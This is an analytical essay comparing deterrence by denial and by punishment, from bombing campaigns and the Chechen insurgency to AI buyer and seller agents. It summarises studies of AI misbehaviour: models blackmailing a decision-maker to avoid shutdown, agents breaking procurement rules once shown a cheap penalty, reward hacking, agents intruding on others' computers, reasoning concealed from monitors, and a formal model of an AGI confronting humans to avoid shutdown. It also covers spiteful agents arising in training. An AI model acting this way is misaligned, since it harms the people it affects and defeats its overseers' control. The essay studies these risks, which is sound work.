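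Finally, the earlier model includes the resources a defender needs to acquire the means to punish, but not the resources needed to use them. Counting the time an agent spends on each round of sham offers would favour denial, at least where attacks are frequent enough that the agent often has to carry out its threats.

### Evidence from wars

The best-known comparison of the two methods is Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996). Pape examined 40 strategic air campaigns, from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War, to see whether bombing made the target accept the attacker's demands. When it did, it was mostly because the target came to believe it could not win militarily. Bombing civilians or the civilian economy rarely, if ever, worked.

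Pape's 2022 article *Hammer and Anvil*, which restates the book's argument, compares the American bombing of North Vietnam in 1965–68 with the campaigns of 1972. The earlier bombing killed more civilians and did more economic damage, but achieved nothing. The later bombing helped bring the North to the negotiating table. Pape argues that this was because the North had switched by 1972 from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion, which aircraft and South Vietnamese troops could stop together. If he is right, the more punishing campaign was less coercive, and denial worked only once the North had adopted a plan that air power could defeat.

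Horowitz and Reiter (2001) tested a similar idea statistically in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, using all attempts at coercion from the air between 1917 and 1999. They found that coercion was more likely to succeed when the target's military was more vulnerable, but that the vulnerability of its civilians made no difference.

According to War on the Rocks, scholars often found Pape's categories too mechanistic. A critique published by Air University, part of the US Air Force, also objects that he judged air operations in isolation from the fighting on land and at sea. Pape himself concedes that successful coercion usually takes nearly as long and costs nearly as much as fighting to the end. He also concedes that between nuclear powers, the risk of terrible punishment can work even if the threat is not fully credible. This second concession fits the version of Nakao's model in which severe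 punishment beats denial.

Most of Pape's cases also concern making a government give something up, which may be harder than persuading it not to attack. Studies of deterrence itself have more mixed results. Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, examined 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which a state tried to protect another from attack. Deterrence succeeded more often when the balance of forces near the threatened state favoured the defender, but the defender's possession of nuclear weapons was not associated with success. Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, studied 58 cases and found that deterrence was more likely to succeed when the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory. But Huth (1990), in *The Extended Deterrent Value of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded that nuclear weapons do add to deterrence against a state that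 has none, and Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, found that both nuclear weapons and the balance of forces affect attackers' and defenders' decisions.

All of these studies of deterrence look at crises, which makes the strongest threats hard to see. Fearon (1994) explains in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* that states choose which disputes to start, so the ones that reach a crisis are not a fair sample. The data would leave out both a threat of punishment so frightening that nobody tests it and a defence so strong that nobody attacks it, so it is hard to say which method the bias favours.

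In *Denial and punishment in the North Caucasus*, Toft and Zhukov (2012) tracked insurgent violence in 7,584 towns and villages in southern Russia every month from July 2000 to December 2008. They counted it as denial when Russian forces sealed off a whole town or village, and as punishment when they raided, shelled or bombed it. Punishment was associated with more than ten times the risk of new violence in previously peaceful places, and roughly twice the risk of further violence in places that were already violent.

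They then simulated what would happen if the Russian government always responded the same way. The average monthly chance of an attack in any one place started at 0.20%. By the third month it was 0.15% with denial, 0.18% with both denial and punishment, 0.21% with no action and 0.25% with punishment alone. This suggests that the government would have done better to do nothing than to punish.

Punishment may not have caused the violence, since troops may raid places where they already expect trouble. Toft and Zhukov partly answer this objection by showing that places Russia sealed off and places it punished had averaged almost the same number of attacks in the month before (0.90 and 0.89). However, they had only 333 cases of denial, against 1,505 of punishment. Sealing off a town stopped violence from spreading but did not noticeably shorten it where it had already begun. A cordon also stops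 insurgents whether or not it changes their minds, so some of its success was defence rather than deterrence in Snyder's sense. Toft and Zhukov caution against extrapolating from one conflict.

Other research on the same region reached a different conclusion. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, compared Chechen villages shelled by Russian artillery with similar villages that were not shelled. Attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. *Random or Retributive?* (2016) replies that a short-term fall in the places under fire does not show that such violence works overall.

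The amount of punishment may explain part of the disagreement. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes a later study in which Zhukov examined more than 35,000 incidents of government violence in Chechnya and data from 71 other countries. The study suggests that a government is worst off when it uses some repression but not enough, because it angers the population and leaves the rebels able to fight. If so, the straight line for punishment in Nakao's model is wrong for small amounts, where punishing a little may be worse than not punishing at all. This may not apply to online sellers, because an agent's sham offers would not anger them the way government violence angers a population.

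### Whether AI attackers weigh costs

Both methods assume an attacker that compares costs and benefits. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether language models make this comparison. In earlier experiments, models acting as agents in a simulated company sometimes blackmailed a decision-maker who was about to shut them down. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* added a stated audit probability, from 0 to 95%, to the models' instructions. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points across the three models, which included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The models also increasingly discussed the probability in their written reasoning.

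This is good evidence that what a model expects to happen affects whether it attacks. It is weaker evidence about punishment, because an audit might stop the blackmail, expose it afterwards, or remind the model that its developers disapprove. Sonnet 4 also behaved much better when its instructions stated that the scenario was a test, about as well as it did under a high probability of audit, while Opus 4 hardly changed.

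The experiment also varied who would be harmed. Some versions included a warning that engineers would lose their jobs or that other copies of the agent would be shut down. The models generally acknowledged these consequences, but the warnings did not consistently change their behavior. Self-preservation outweighed the named harm, so the warnings added little or nothing to c.

Stating a penalty can even reduce compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models buy toner for a company. The instructions said that state regulation required a supplier with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. With no mention of a penalty, ten of the models obeyed every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, which made breaking the rule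 cheaper on average, seven models obeyed less often. Compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, while five models still obeyed every time.

Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The fine had made lateness something parents could pay for. In terms of the attacker's condition, the models that changed did consider costs, but they began to calculate only when someone gave them figures, and the figures favoured cheating. A buyer's agent that announces a small, unlikely penalty for false listings might similarly persuade a seller's agent that lying is one of its options. An inspection is less likely to have this effect, because it gives the seller's agent no penalty to weigh against the gain from lying.

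Not all the models weighed costs reliably, either. In another version the rule was explicitly optional, but an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, so a certified supplier was much cheaper on average. Four models chose a certified supplier every time, but Gemini 3 Flash did so only 18% of the time. A defender who doesn't know which model they face can't assume that a larger penalty will work.

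*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence from training. It applies economic theory to models that exploit flaws in how developers reward them, and reports that frequent audits curbed this behaviour. Most of its experiments used models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

Real incidents give less support to threatening AI agents. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reviewed 18 incidents in which agents broke rules; in several, they broke into other organisations' computers. Theories of crime concerned with opportunities and safeguards fitted these incidents better than classical deterrence did. The paper's advice includes making misconduct harder and less rewarding, which is denial. It also cites experiments in which penalising a model for what it wrote in its reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor, so punishment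 can teach concealment. However, the incidents are not a fair sample, because they leave out any agents that a threat deterred.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that deterrence might not work at all on an AI that nobody controls. Deterrence needs an adversary that notices threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and they think a highly capable, self-preserving AI is unlikely to have those incentives. Sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect once the AI can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power.

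This argument's claim about weighing consequences is doubtful, because existing models respond to a stated chance of an audit. Its claim about copying is stronger, because an AI with a thousand copies loses little when someone destroys one of them, even if it weighs consequences carefully.

Threatening to shut such an AI down could also backfire. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI with goals its designers did not intend, which must decide whether to confront humans to remove the risk of shutdown. For almost all goals, the AI does best by avoiding shutdown, though a large enough loss from confrontation can deter it. Suppose the AI gains 1 unit in each period and values each period 1% less than the one before. If it faces a 1% chance of shutdown per period, deterring it takes a loss of about 50 units. If the chance is 10%, it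 takes a loss of about 91 units, because the AI has much more to gain by removing the risk.

Most of the levers that Generous and colleagues expect to fail are forms of punishment. They instead recommend monitoring, tighter secrecy about how defenders detect malicious AI, and teams and resources prepared in advance. These measures could stop an uncontrolled AI even if nothing can discourage it. But an AI that loses nothing when an attempt fails (L close to zero) will keep trying, so the defence has to work every time.

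## Credibility, attribution and mistakes

In Nakao's example, punishment deterred far less when the defender carried it out only half the time. An agent may let an attacker go because retaliating no longer serves a purpose, or because it doesn't know who the attacker was. The case for relying on denial rests partly on these two weaknesses. Its first premise is that a defender wants its defence to work when an attack comes, but may have no reason to carry out a punishment that leaves it worse off.

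### Reasoning backwards from an attack

*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) studies a game with two moves. The first player, in the attacker's position, can share $20, keeping $7 and leaving $13 for the defender, or grab most of the money. If the attacker grabs, the defender can accept, which gives the attacker $17 and the defender $3, or punish, which leaves both with nothing.

Game theorists solve a game like this by starting with the last move. Once the attacker has grabbed, the defender chooses between $3 and nothing, so a defender who cares only about money accepts. The attacker can foresee this, so it grabs, expecting $17 instead of the $7 it would get from sharing. Warning the attacker in advance does not help, because the defender will still face the same choice after the grab. A defender who understands this may be unable to sincerely intend to punish.

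Suppose the defender could block the grab instead. Blocking costs it $1, so it ends up with $12, while the attacker wastes $2 on the attempt and ends up with $5. The defender prefers $12 to $3, so it would block, and the attacker foresees this and shares. The defender doesn't need a reputation or a temper, because it would want to block anyway. A buyer's agent that inspects a phone is in much the same position. It wants to find the fault, whereas making sham offers after the seller has the money would only take up its time.

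The premise needs a qualification when the defender must pay for its defence before knowing whether anyone is attacking. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) mentions this problem in research on audits, where an auditor may have no incentive to keep checking. Suppose an inspection costs the buyer $3, exposes any false listing, and saves $150 when it does. Inspecting is worthwhile only if more than 2% of listings are false. If inspections drive lying below that level, a calculating buyer stops inspecting and sellers start lying again.

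Denial can have a credibility problem too, but a smaller one. Lying settles at around 2% of listings, whereas in the grabbing game the attacker always grabs. A developer can also avoid the problem by making the agent inspect by default, or by using a measure that doesn't require a decision each time, such as a payment service that releases the money only after delivery.

### Reputation, anger and commitment

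Threats often do work on people, so the backwards reasoning must leave something out. It may be leaving out reputation, since a defender might punish one attacker to frighten the next. But the economist Reinhard Selten described a problem with this explanation in 1978. In his "chain-store paradox", a chain has a shop in each of many towns, and a local competitor in each town decides in turn whether to open. The chain could start a price war against the first few competitors to frighten the rest. But in the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain won't fight there. Everyone knows this, so a fight in the second-last town wouldn't frighten anyone either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town.

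The usual solution assumes that competitors aren't sure what kind of chain they face. If the chain might enjoy price wars, even one that hates them has a reason to fight early on, so that competitors keep suspecting it enjoys them. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2025) adds public signals that arrive over time about what the chain is really like. With more towns ahead, the chain has more to gain from looking tough, but there are also more signals that could expose a bluff.

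An AI agent would give off many such signals. Its developer may publish how it is meant to behave, researchers may test it, and thousands of copies may be dealing with different sellers at once. A false reputation for toughness would be hard to keep up, though a true one would spread quickly. (Agents that expect to deal with each other again can also discipline a cheat by ending the relationship.)

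Anger is another remedy. In the theory that Dufwenberg and colleagues test, frustration is the gap between what a player expected and the most the player can still get. A defender who expected $13 and can now get at most $3 has a frustration of 10. Accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to this defender, where 17 is the attacker's payoff and θ measures how strongly frustration makes the defender want to hurt the attacker. Punishing is worth 0, so the defender punishes if θ is above about 0.018. A defender who expected the grab isn't frustrated and accepts whatever the value of θ.

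This means a verbal threat can affect what the players do, even though the backwards reasoning implies it can't. If the defender threatens to punish and both players believe it, the defender comes to expect $13. A grab then makes the defender angry enough to carry out the threat.

Dufwenberg and colleagues tried this on 294 people, who played 20 rounds for money with changing partners. Punishing cost the defender between $1 and $5, depending on the round. In half the sessions, the defender could send the attacker a message. Attackers shared 58% of the time in those sessions and 41% in the others. In the version of the game described above, attackers shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after any other message. When attackers grabbed, defenders who had made a threat punished 43% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had sent another message.

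The defenders chose whether to threaten, so some of that last difference could come from people who would have punished anyway. But comparisons that account for differences between individuals show a difference in the same direction. The experiment is good evidence that people carry out threats that a purely calculating player would drop.

It also shows that the effect is limited. Defenders who had threatened to punish still left 57% of grabs unpunished. In the sessions without messages, defenders punished 65% of grabs when it cost them $1 but only 8% when it cost them $5. With the payoffs above, an attacker who cares only about money should share only if the chance of punishment is above 59%. In the message sessions of the simple game, attackers put that chance at 60% on average, while defenders' stated plans averaged 45%. Threats therefore seem to have worked partly because attackers overestimated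 the chance of punishment, and an AI attacker that had watched thousands of such games might not make the same mistake.

Finally, a defender can give up in advance the choice of whether to retaliate. Armed forces do this when they announce a doctrine and penalise commanders who depart from it, or when they let commanders retaliate without asking the government first. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, every attacker attacks less often when the defender can commit like this. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less control over it. Spite could also make an AI agent's threats more credible, but a spiteful agent might want to punish in other situations too.

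### Commitments that others can inspect

An AI agent seems well suited to binding commitments because it is a program that others could in principle read. If a seller's agent could see that the buyer's agent always makes sham offers after a false listing, the seller's agent would have no reason to doubt the threat. In the grabbing game, if the defender's code forces it to punish a grab, the attacker shares.

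This is harder than it sounds for an LLM agent, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules. People can read its written instructions, but models don't always follow them. A developer could put the punishment in a short piece of ordinary code outside the model, which others could check. They would still need to know that the code is running and that the owner can't switch it off. After the attack, the owner has the same reason to cancel the sham offers as a human buyer would. But if the owner can't cancel them, nobody can stop them when the agent has made a mistake.

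Attackers can make commitments too. Suppose the seller's agent runs on fixed code that posts false listings and visibly ignores every threat. It is like Schelling's unmanned vehicle, except that someone deliberately made it unresponsive. If a buyer's agent then commits itself to punishing, it will have to carry out the punishment to its own detriment and won't prevent any lies.

Inspectable commitments work best when they are simple and narrow. For example, a few lines of code can make a payment service pay the seller's deposit to the buyer if an agreed inspector rejects the phone, and both sides can read the rule before they trade. So inspectable code may solve much of the credibility problem, but mostly by moving the penalty out of the agent. It gives developers little reason to make the agent itself punitive.

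### Proving that a defence works

Attackers have to believe in a defence as well, or it will stop attacks without discouraging them. *Beyond deterrence* argues that a defence is easier to convey than a threat of punishment. A state can show its defences in exercises and demonstrations, but can't easily show that it would be willing to punish someone later.

That is more convincing for armies than for software. Anyone can claim that their agent catches 99% of false listings, whether or not it does. Heavy spending doesn't prove that a defence works either. The United States funded BioWatch, a system meant to detect biological attacks, for years, and its technology performed poorly. The best proof is to show how the defence works or let outsiders try to beat it, but both can teach attackers how to get past it.

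In the false listing example, the seller will lie unless it thinks the checks work more than about 83% of the time. Suppose they work 90% of the time, but sellers guess 50%. The buyer's agent then catches most lies but deters almost none. If it explains its checks, sellers will believe in them but will also find some of the gaps. The disclosure is worthwhile if the true rate falls only to 85%, because sellers stop lying. If it falls to 80%, they keep lying and succeed 20% of the time instead of 10%.

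Some defences work just as well when the attacker understands them. If a buyer's agent inspects one phone in three at random, it can announce this, because sellers still can't tell which phones it will pick. The method behind good encryption can also be public, as long as the key stays secret. A filter that looks for suspicious wording is much harder to advertise safely, because a seller who knows the rules can rewrite the message until it passes. An independent tester can publish how often a defence held without explaining how it works, although the result goes out of date as attackers improve.

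Disbelief weakens denial less than it weakens punishment, though. A seller who wrongly doubts the inspection still has to go through it, but a threatened punishment comes only after the seller has the money. *Beyond deterrence* makes the related point that denial leaves a defender with more options once deterrence has failed.

### When hardening looks like weakness

A less obvious objection is that strengthening a defence can invite attack. In *Denial and Punishment in Deterrence*, Di Lonardo, Kavakli and Tyson observe that enemies tend to doubt both a defender's ability to deny and its willingness to punish. Their game-theoretic model shows that reducing the first doubt can increase the second. Leaders who would never retaliate can deter attacks only by building up their defences, so an enemy who sees a leader doing this may conclude that the leader won't retaliate.

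The attacker's condition shows how this could happen. With the same false listing, the seller gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 2 if it fails. If the buyer's checks work half the time and there is no punishment, the seller gains 4 on average by lying. If the seller thinks there is also an even chance of a punishment of 10, lying loses 1 on average, so the seller stays honest.

The buyer's agent now invests in better checks. Sellers think the investment is equally likely to raise the success rate to 90% or to do nothing, so they expect the checks to work 70% of the time. Lying would then be worth 1.6 without punishment. If sellers take the investment as a sign that the agent never punishes, they start lying, even though the checks are better than before.

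This depends on several conditions. Sellers must have been unsure whether the agent would punish, and this uncertainty must have been deterring them from lying. Agents that don't punish must be more likely to invest in checks than agents that do. Di Lonardo and colleagues stress that the results of the investment must also be uncertain. If sellers knew that the new checks would work 90% of the time, lying would be worth −0.8 and they would stay honest even if they didn't fear punishment.

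Some of these conditions would fail for an agent that openly relies on denial. Sellers already know that it won't punish, so they learn nothing new about its resolve when it adopts better checks. They would also learn little if every agent on the marketplace used the checks by default. But a developer who announces that its agents never punish gives up whatever deterrence came from sellers' uncertainty about punishment, so the announcement is safest after the checks have been shown to work.

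### Finding the right culprit

The second premise of the case for denial is that a defender has to identify the right culprit to punish an attack, but not to block one. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) argue that identifying the culprit is difficult after a cyberattack because the forensic work takes a lot of skill and attackers can easily disguise themselves.

Baliga and colleagues recount how the United States nearly made a serious mistake in 1998. Someone was breaking into American military computers while the government prepared for possible action against Iraq, and the attacks appeared to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the attackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

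Such errors make punishment less likely to reach the attacker, which lowers q in the attacker's condition. Baliga and colleagues show that they also have other effects, using a model with one defender and several possible attackers. The defender gains by retaliating against the right one but loses by retaliating against the wrong one, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough. The defender can miss an attack, see an attack that never happened, or blame the wrong party.

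In this model, attackers can hide behind one another. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others have less to fear and also attack more. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence exploited this when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a prime suspect because of its earlier attacks.

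Better detection can even increase attacks. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which Iran is the defender and either Israel or Saudi Arabia might attack it. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. It misses a third of each country's attacks. Detected Israeli attacks all look Israeli, while half of detected Saudi attacks look Saudi and half look Israeli. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. An attack that looks Israeli is then 76% likely to be Israeli, just enough for Iran to retaliate, and an attack that looks Saudi is certain to be Saudi.

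Iran now improves its detectors and no longer misses any Israeli attacks, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. This sets off a chain of effects:

1. An attack that looks Saudi is now more likely to be Israeli than Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia.
2. Saudi Arabia has nothing to fear and attacks at every opportunity.
3. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi. The chance that such an attack is really Israeli falls to 62%, so Iran stops retaliating against Israel too.
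4. Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

If Iran had used the same detectors to block attacks, the improvement would simply have let it stop all Israeli attacks instead of two-thirds of them.

More precise evidence can also weaken deterrence. In another of their examples, investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korean attackers use. Finding the snippet proves North Korea's guilt, but when it is missing, the investigators now doubt that North Korea was responsible for attacks they would previously have blamed on it. North Korea gets away with more attacks, and attacks at 33% of its opportunities instead of 25%. Adding a milder weapon to the defender's options can weaken deterrence too, because when the defender is unsure who attacked, it may choose the milder weapon over the harsher one.

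In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender can correctly identify who carried out the new ones. The model assumes that a defender who is certain of the culprit wants to retaliate, so even an agent whose threats were fully credible would face the difficulties described above.

### How often retaliation hits the innocent

False alarms matter most when attackers are rare. Suppose a buyer's agent deals with 10,000 sellers, of whom 1% try to cheat it. Its detector catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest sellers.

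| | Sellers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 100 | 90 |
| Honest sellers | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Of the 585 sellers that the detector flags, 495 are honest, so about 85% of the agent's retaliation would target honest sellers. If its sham offers cost each target $50, honest sellers would lose $24,750 in total and cheats $4,500. If the agent instead used the detector to decide whom not to buy from, each of the 495 honest sellers would lose one sale and could offer the phone to someone else.

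The threat might still deter cheating, because cheating raises a seller's chance of punishment from 5% to 90%. But an agent that is unwilling to hurt honest sellers won't carry out the threat, because a flagged seller is probably innocent. A flagged seller is more likely to be guilty than innocent only if more than about 5% of sellers cheat. If the threat reduces cheating, a larger share of flags will be false alarms, which makes the threat less credible. Baliga and colleagues find something similar, and conclude that a defender who can commit itself should sometimes commit to retaliating less after ambiguous signals.

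Punishment has one advantage over a filter: an agent could gather more evidence before it retaliates, while a filter must decide before the sale. If the agent required a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests made their mistakes independently, it would flag 81 cheats and about 25 honest sellers, so 23% of those punished would be innocent. Courts work roughly like this, but few phone sales would justify the cost. Two tests based on the same messages would also tend to make the same mistakes.

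A filter's errors can be serious too. Losing one sale in twenty is a nuisance for an honest seller. But if every buyer's agent on a marketplace used the same filter, the seller could lose every sale, which may be worse than most punishments.

A defender may correctly identify the AI agent that attacked and its owner, but still punish another victim, because someone else may have hijacked the agent. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning showed that such hijacking is possible. Baliga and colleagues quote a similar worry about computers in China, which outsiders have a reason to capture and attack from because everyone will suspect the Chinese government.

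Others could exploit an agent's reputation for punishing. A dishonest seller might hijack a rival's agent and use it to cheat a buyer's agent that is known to retaliate, so that the buyer's agent ruins the rival. An agent that only blocks attacks could not be used this way. However, some penalty for the owners of hijacked agents might persuade them to secure their agents better. A court or marketplace could set the penalty according to how careless the owner had been, which the agent under attack cannot judge.

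### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne's simulations offer some evidence on how language models respond to punishment. Three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose their actual one, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear attack.

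Nuclear weapons rarely made an opponent back down. When a model used tactical nuclear weapons (the smaller kind meant for military targets) or something more severe, its opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 4 of 28 cases, or 14%, though elsewhere the paper gives 18% for the same threshold. Opponents de-escalated somewhat more often after conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), backing down after 27% of the 285 that the models made.

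This shows that current training methods don't guarantee that a model will back down when punished. An agent that relied on punishment to deter another agent could easily end up in an exchange of retaliation. War on the Rocks objects that games between models reveal little about how human leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis. That objection is reasonable but matters less when the question is how models behave.

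There are better reasons for caution. The rules rewarded escalation, because whichever side took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. In several scenarios, the models were also told that backing down would lead to disaster, such as the collapse of their alliances or the destruction of their government. In the attacker's condition, this makes S, the payoff from not attacking, extremely low, so even a severe punishment might not deter an attack. S is much higher for a seller's agent that can always sell an honest phone.

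The 28 cases also concern wars that had already gone nuclear. They test whether punishment can make an opponent stop, which the bombing campaigns Pape studied suggest is difficult, rather than whether the threat of punishment prevents a first attack. The models seldom gave way whatever happened, and none ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

The simulation also introduced accidents. Each time a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. The opponent saw only the result, so it could not tell an accident from a deliberate attack. This rule, the subject of *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* (2026), caused accidents in 86% of the games and led to two of the three all-out nuclear attacks. Because the rule only made actions more extreme, it probably exaggerates the danger of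 mistakes. But it does reproduce a real hazard of punishment, since the victim of an accident may retaliate as if it were deliberate.

Restraint can make an agent easy to exploit if other agents know it is unwilling to retaliate. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced moderate actions and then took them, and it lost all four of those games against the other models because its opponents had learned that they could escalate safely. When a deadline made defeat certain unless it acted, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight games. But GPT-5.2 could not rely on denial, because none of the 30 options let a state block an attack without escalating. The simulations therefore did not test an agent that declines to punish but is hard to beat.

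## What a willingness to punish does to a trained agent

A developer could make an agent's threats credible by training it to want to punish. The third premise of the case for denial is that such training may go too far and produce an agent that values harm for its own sake.

### One punishment, three motives

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, under at least some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. Vengefulness is spite towards those the agent thinks have wronged it or broken a norm. General spite has no such condition, and spite can also be limited to a particular group. Instrumental punishment isn't spite, because the agent punishes only to prevent later attacks.

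Three buyer's agents could all make sham offers to a seller who posted a false listing, each with a different motive. Their behaviour would differ only if the circumstances changed.

| Situation | Instrumental punisher | Vengeful agent | Generally spiteful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheat will sell again | Punishes | Punishes | Punishes |
| The cheat is leaving for good and nobody else will hear of it | Does nothing | Punishes | Punishes |
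| An honest seller is easy to hurt | Does nothing | Does nothing | Hurts the seller |

If a developer trains an agent only on cases like the one in the top row, all three motives produce the right behaviour. The no-harm test can't tell the motives apart either, because all three agents make the sham offers in order to hurt the seller.

Vengefulness may have evolved in people because it deters, but a 2019 review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, which Macé and colleagues quote, found little sign that people have deterrence in mind when they take revenge. They choose punishments to fit the wrong more than to prevent another one. In experimental games, they also take revenge on partners they know they won't meet again.

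### Four routes to spite

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could make an AI system spiteful without anyone intending it.

Spite can earn an agent money by changing what others believe it will do. In the grabbing game, a defender who the attacker knows is angry enough to punish ends up $10 better off than a calm one. Training that rewards money would therefore favour the angry defender, but only if attackers can tell the two apart. In the evolutionary models that Macé and colleagues cite, selection does not favour spiteful preferences when nobody can observe them.

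Spite can also earn reward directly when a developer scores agents against one another. Suppose two buyer's agents earn $20 and $25 in a training exercise, and the developer keeps whichever earned more. If the agent with $20 can spend $2 to cost its rival $10, it wins by $18 to $15. If the developer scored each agent only on its own earnings, the same move would lower its score by $2. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) suggest that this kind of competition could select for vengefulness, aggression and spite in AI systems, as it plausibly did in people. They add that selection continues after training, because developers, customers and regulators influence which models people copy and which they drop.

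A third route is imitation. Language models learn from people, who often retaliate when it does them no good. The defenders who gave up money to punish a grab would be bad examples to train on, because a model could copy their choices very well by wanting to hurt grabbers. Hammond and colleagues also mention the "fixed-pie error", the assumption that one side's gain must be the other's loss. A model that learned this from human negotiators would tend to treat any benefit to a seller as a loss to the model's owner.

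Finally, an agent may learn a rule that works in training and extend it badly to other situations.

### A punishment that training never corrects

Macé and colleagues give a toy example of this last route using a grim trigger, a rule under which an agent cooperates until its partner cheats once and then punishes that partner forever. The machine-written plan in *The Subtle Art of Defection* is a grim trigger.

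Suppose two agents trade with each other many times in training, and either could gain $2 by cheating. Under a mild rule, an agent that is cheated spends $1 to impose a $5 penalty on the other. Under a grim trigger, it spends $200 on a campaign that costs the other $1,000. Either rule makes cheating unprofitable, so both agents learn not to cheat. After that, neither penalty is used, and an agent earns the same under either rule. Training adjusts an agent according to what it earns, so nothing corrects the harsh rule. The difference appears after release, when an honest seller gets a phone's storage capacity wrong and an agent with the harsh rule mistakes the error for cheating and spends $200 of its owner's money on ruining the seller.

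Macé and colleagues add that a plain desire to punish may be simpler to learn than a policy of working out what each punishment would achieve. If so, training might produce the desire first.

In real training, agents make mistakes and try things out, particularly early on, so the grim trigger would sometimes take effect and cost its user money. If a cheat happened by accident in one game in a thousand, the grim trigger would cost an average of 20 cents a game and the mild rule a tenth of a cent. Whether training picks up such a small difference depends on how much earnings vary for other reasons. A developer can make the difference larger by staging false listings and innocent mistakes during training. Macé and colleagues similarly recommend deliberately searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalizing spiteful responses. They also suggest scoring agents on absolute results,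 replacing some zero-sum games, and telling human demonstrators how to behave so that models don't learn spite from them.

### Why a spiteful agent fights more

Two agents that could settle a dispute may fight instead if one of them is spiteful. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent disagree over a $100 refund, and the seller's agent offers to split it. The buyer's agent can accept, or it can go to an arbitrator, which costs each side $20 and gives the buyer a 60% chance of winning the whole amount. A spiteful buyer's agent counts every dollar the seller gets as a loss of 50 cents.

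| Outcome | Buyer gets | Seller gets | Value to an agent without spite | Value to a spiteful agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the refund | $50 | $50 | 50 | 50 − 0.5 × 50 = 25 |
| Arbitration (average) | $40 | $20 | 40 | 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 30 |

An agent that cares only about its owner's money accepts the split, and the two sides share $100. The spiteful agent chooses arbitration, where they share $60 on average, because the fee also costs the seller money and a win for the agent leaves the seller with less. Any agent that counts each dollar the seller gets as a loss to itself of more than about 33 cents would do the same.

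Agreement is still possible, because the spiteful agent would accept $54, which leaves the seller much better off than arbitration would. But the seller's agent may not know it has to offer that much. Macé and colleagues likewise attribute damaging conflict to each side's uncertainty about how the other bargains, and they see spite as making the gamble more tempting.

### Worse deals for agents without spite

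The same figures support an objection that Macé and colleagues raise to their own proposal. Competitors may offer worse deals to an AI they see as less spiteful. A buyer's agent without spite would accept $41, since arbitration is worth only $40 to it. A seller's agent that knew this could keep $59 of the disputed money, but only $46 if it knew the buyer's agent was spiteful. A reputation for spite is therefore worth $13 to the buyer.

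Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be small, and think that reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm. One of their reasons is that other agents may not know how spiteful an AI is. Suppose the seller's agent can't tell. An offer of $54 always works and leaves the seller with $46. An offer of $41 leaves the seller with $59 if the buyer's agent isn't spiteful and an average of $20 if it is. The low offer is better for the seller when fewer than a third of buyers' agents are spiteful. So if a developer whose agents make up 2% of the market removed all their spite, sellers would almost certainly keep making the same offers.

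That reason is weaker for a developer with a large share of the market. If its training cut the proportion of spiteful agents from 40% to 20%, sellers would lower their offers from $54 to $41, leaving every buyer worse off. A commercial agent's temperament is also hard to hide, for the same reasons that a false reputation for toughness is hard to keep up.

Macé and colleagues also point out that some opponents may have committed to a way of bargaining before they learn anything about the AI. A seller's agent with a fixed refund rule has done so, but an LLM agent that assesses each customer could adjust its offers.

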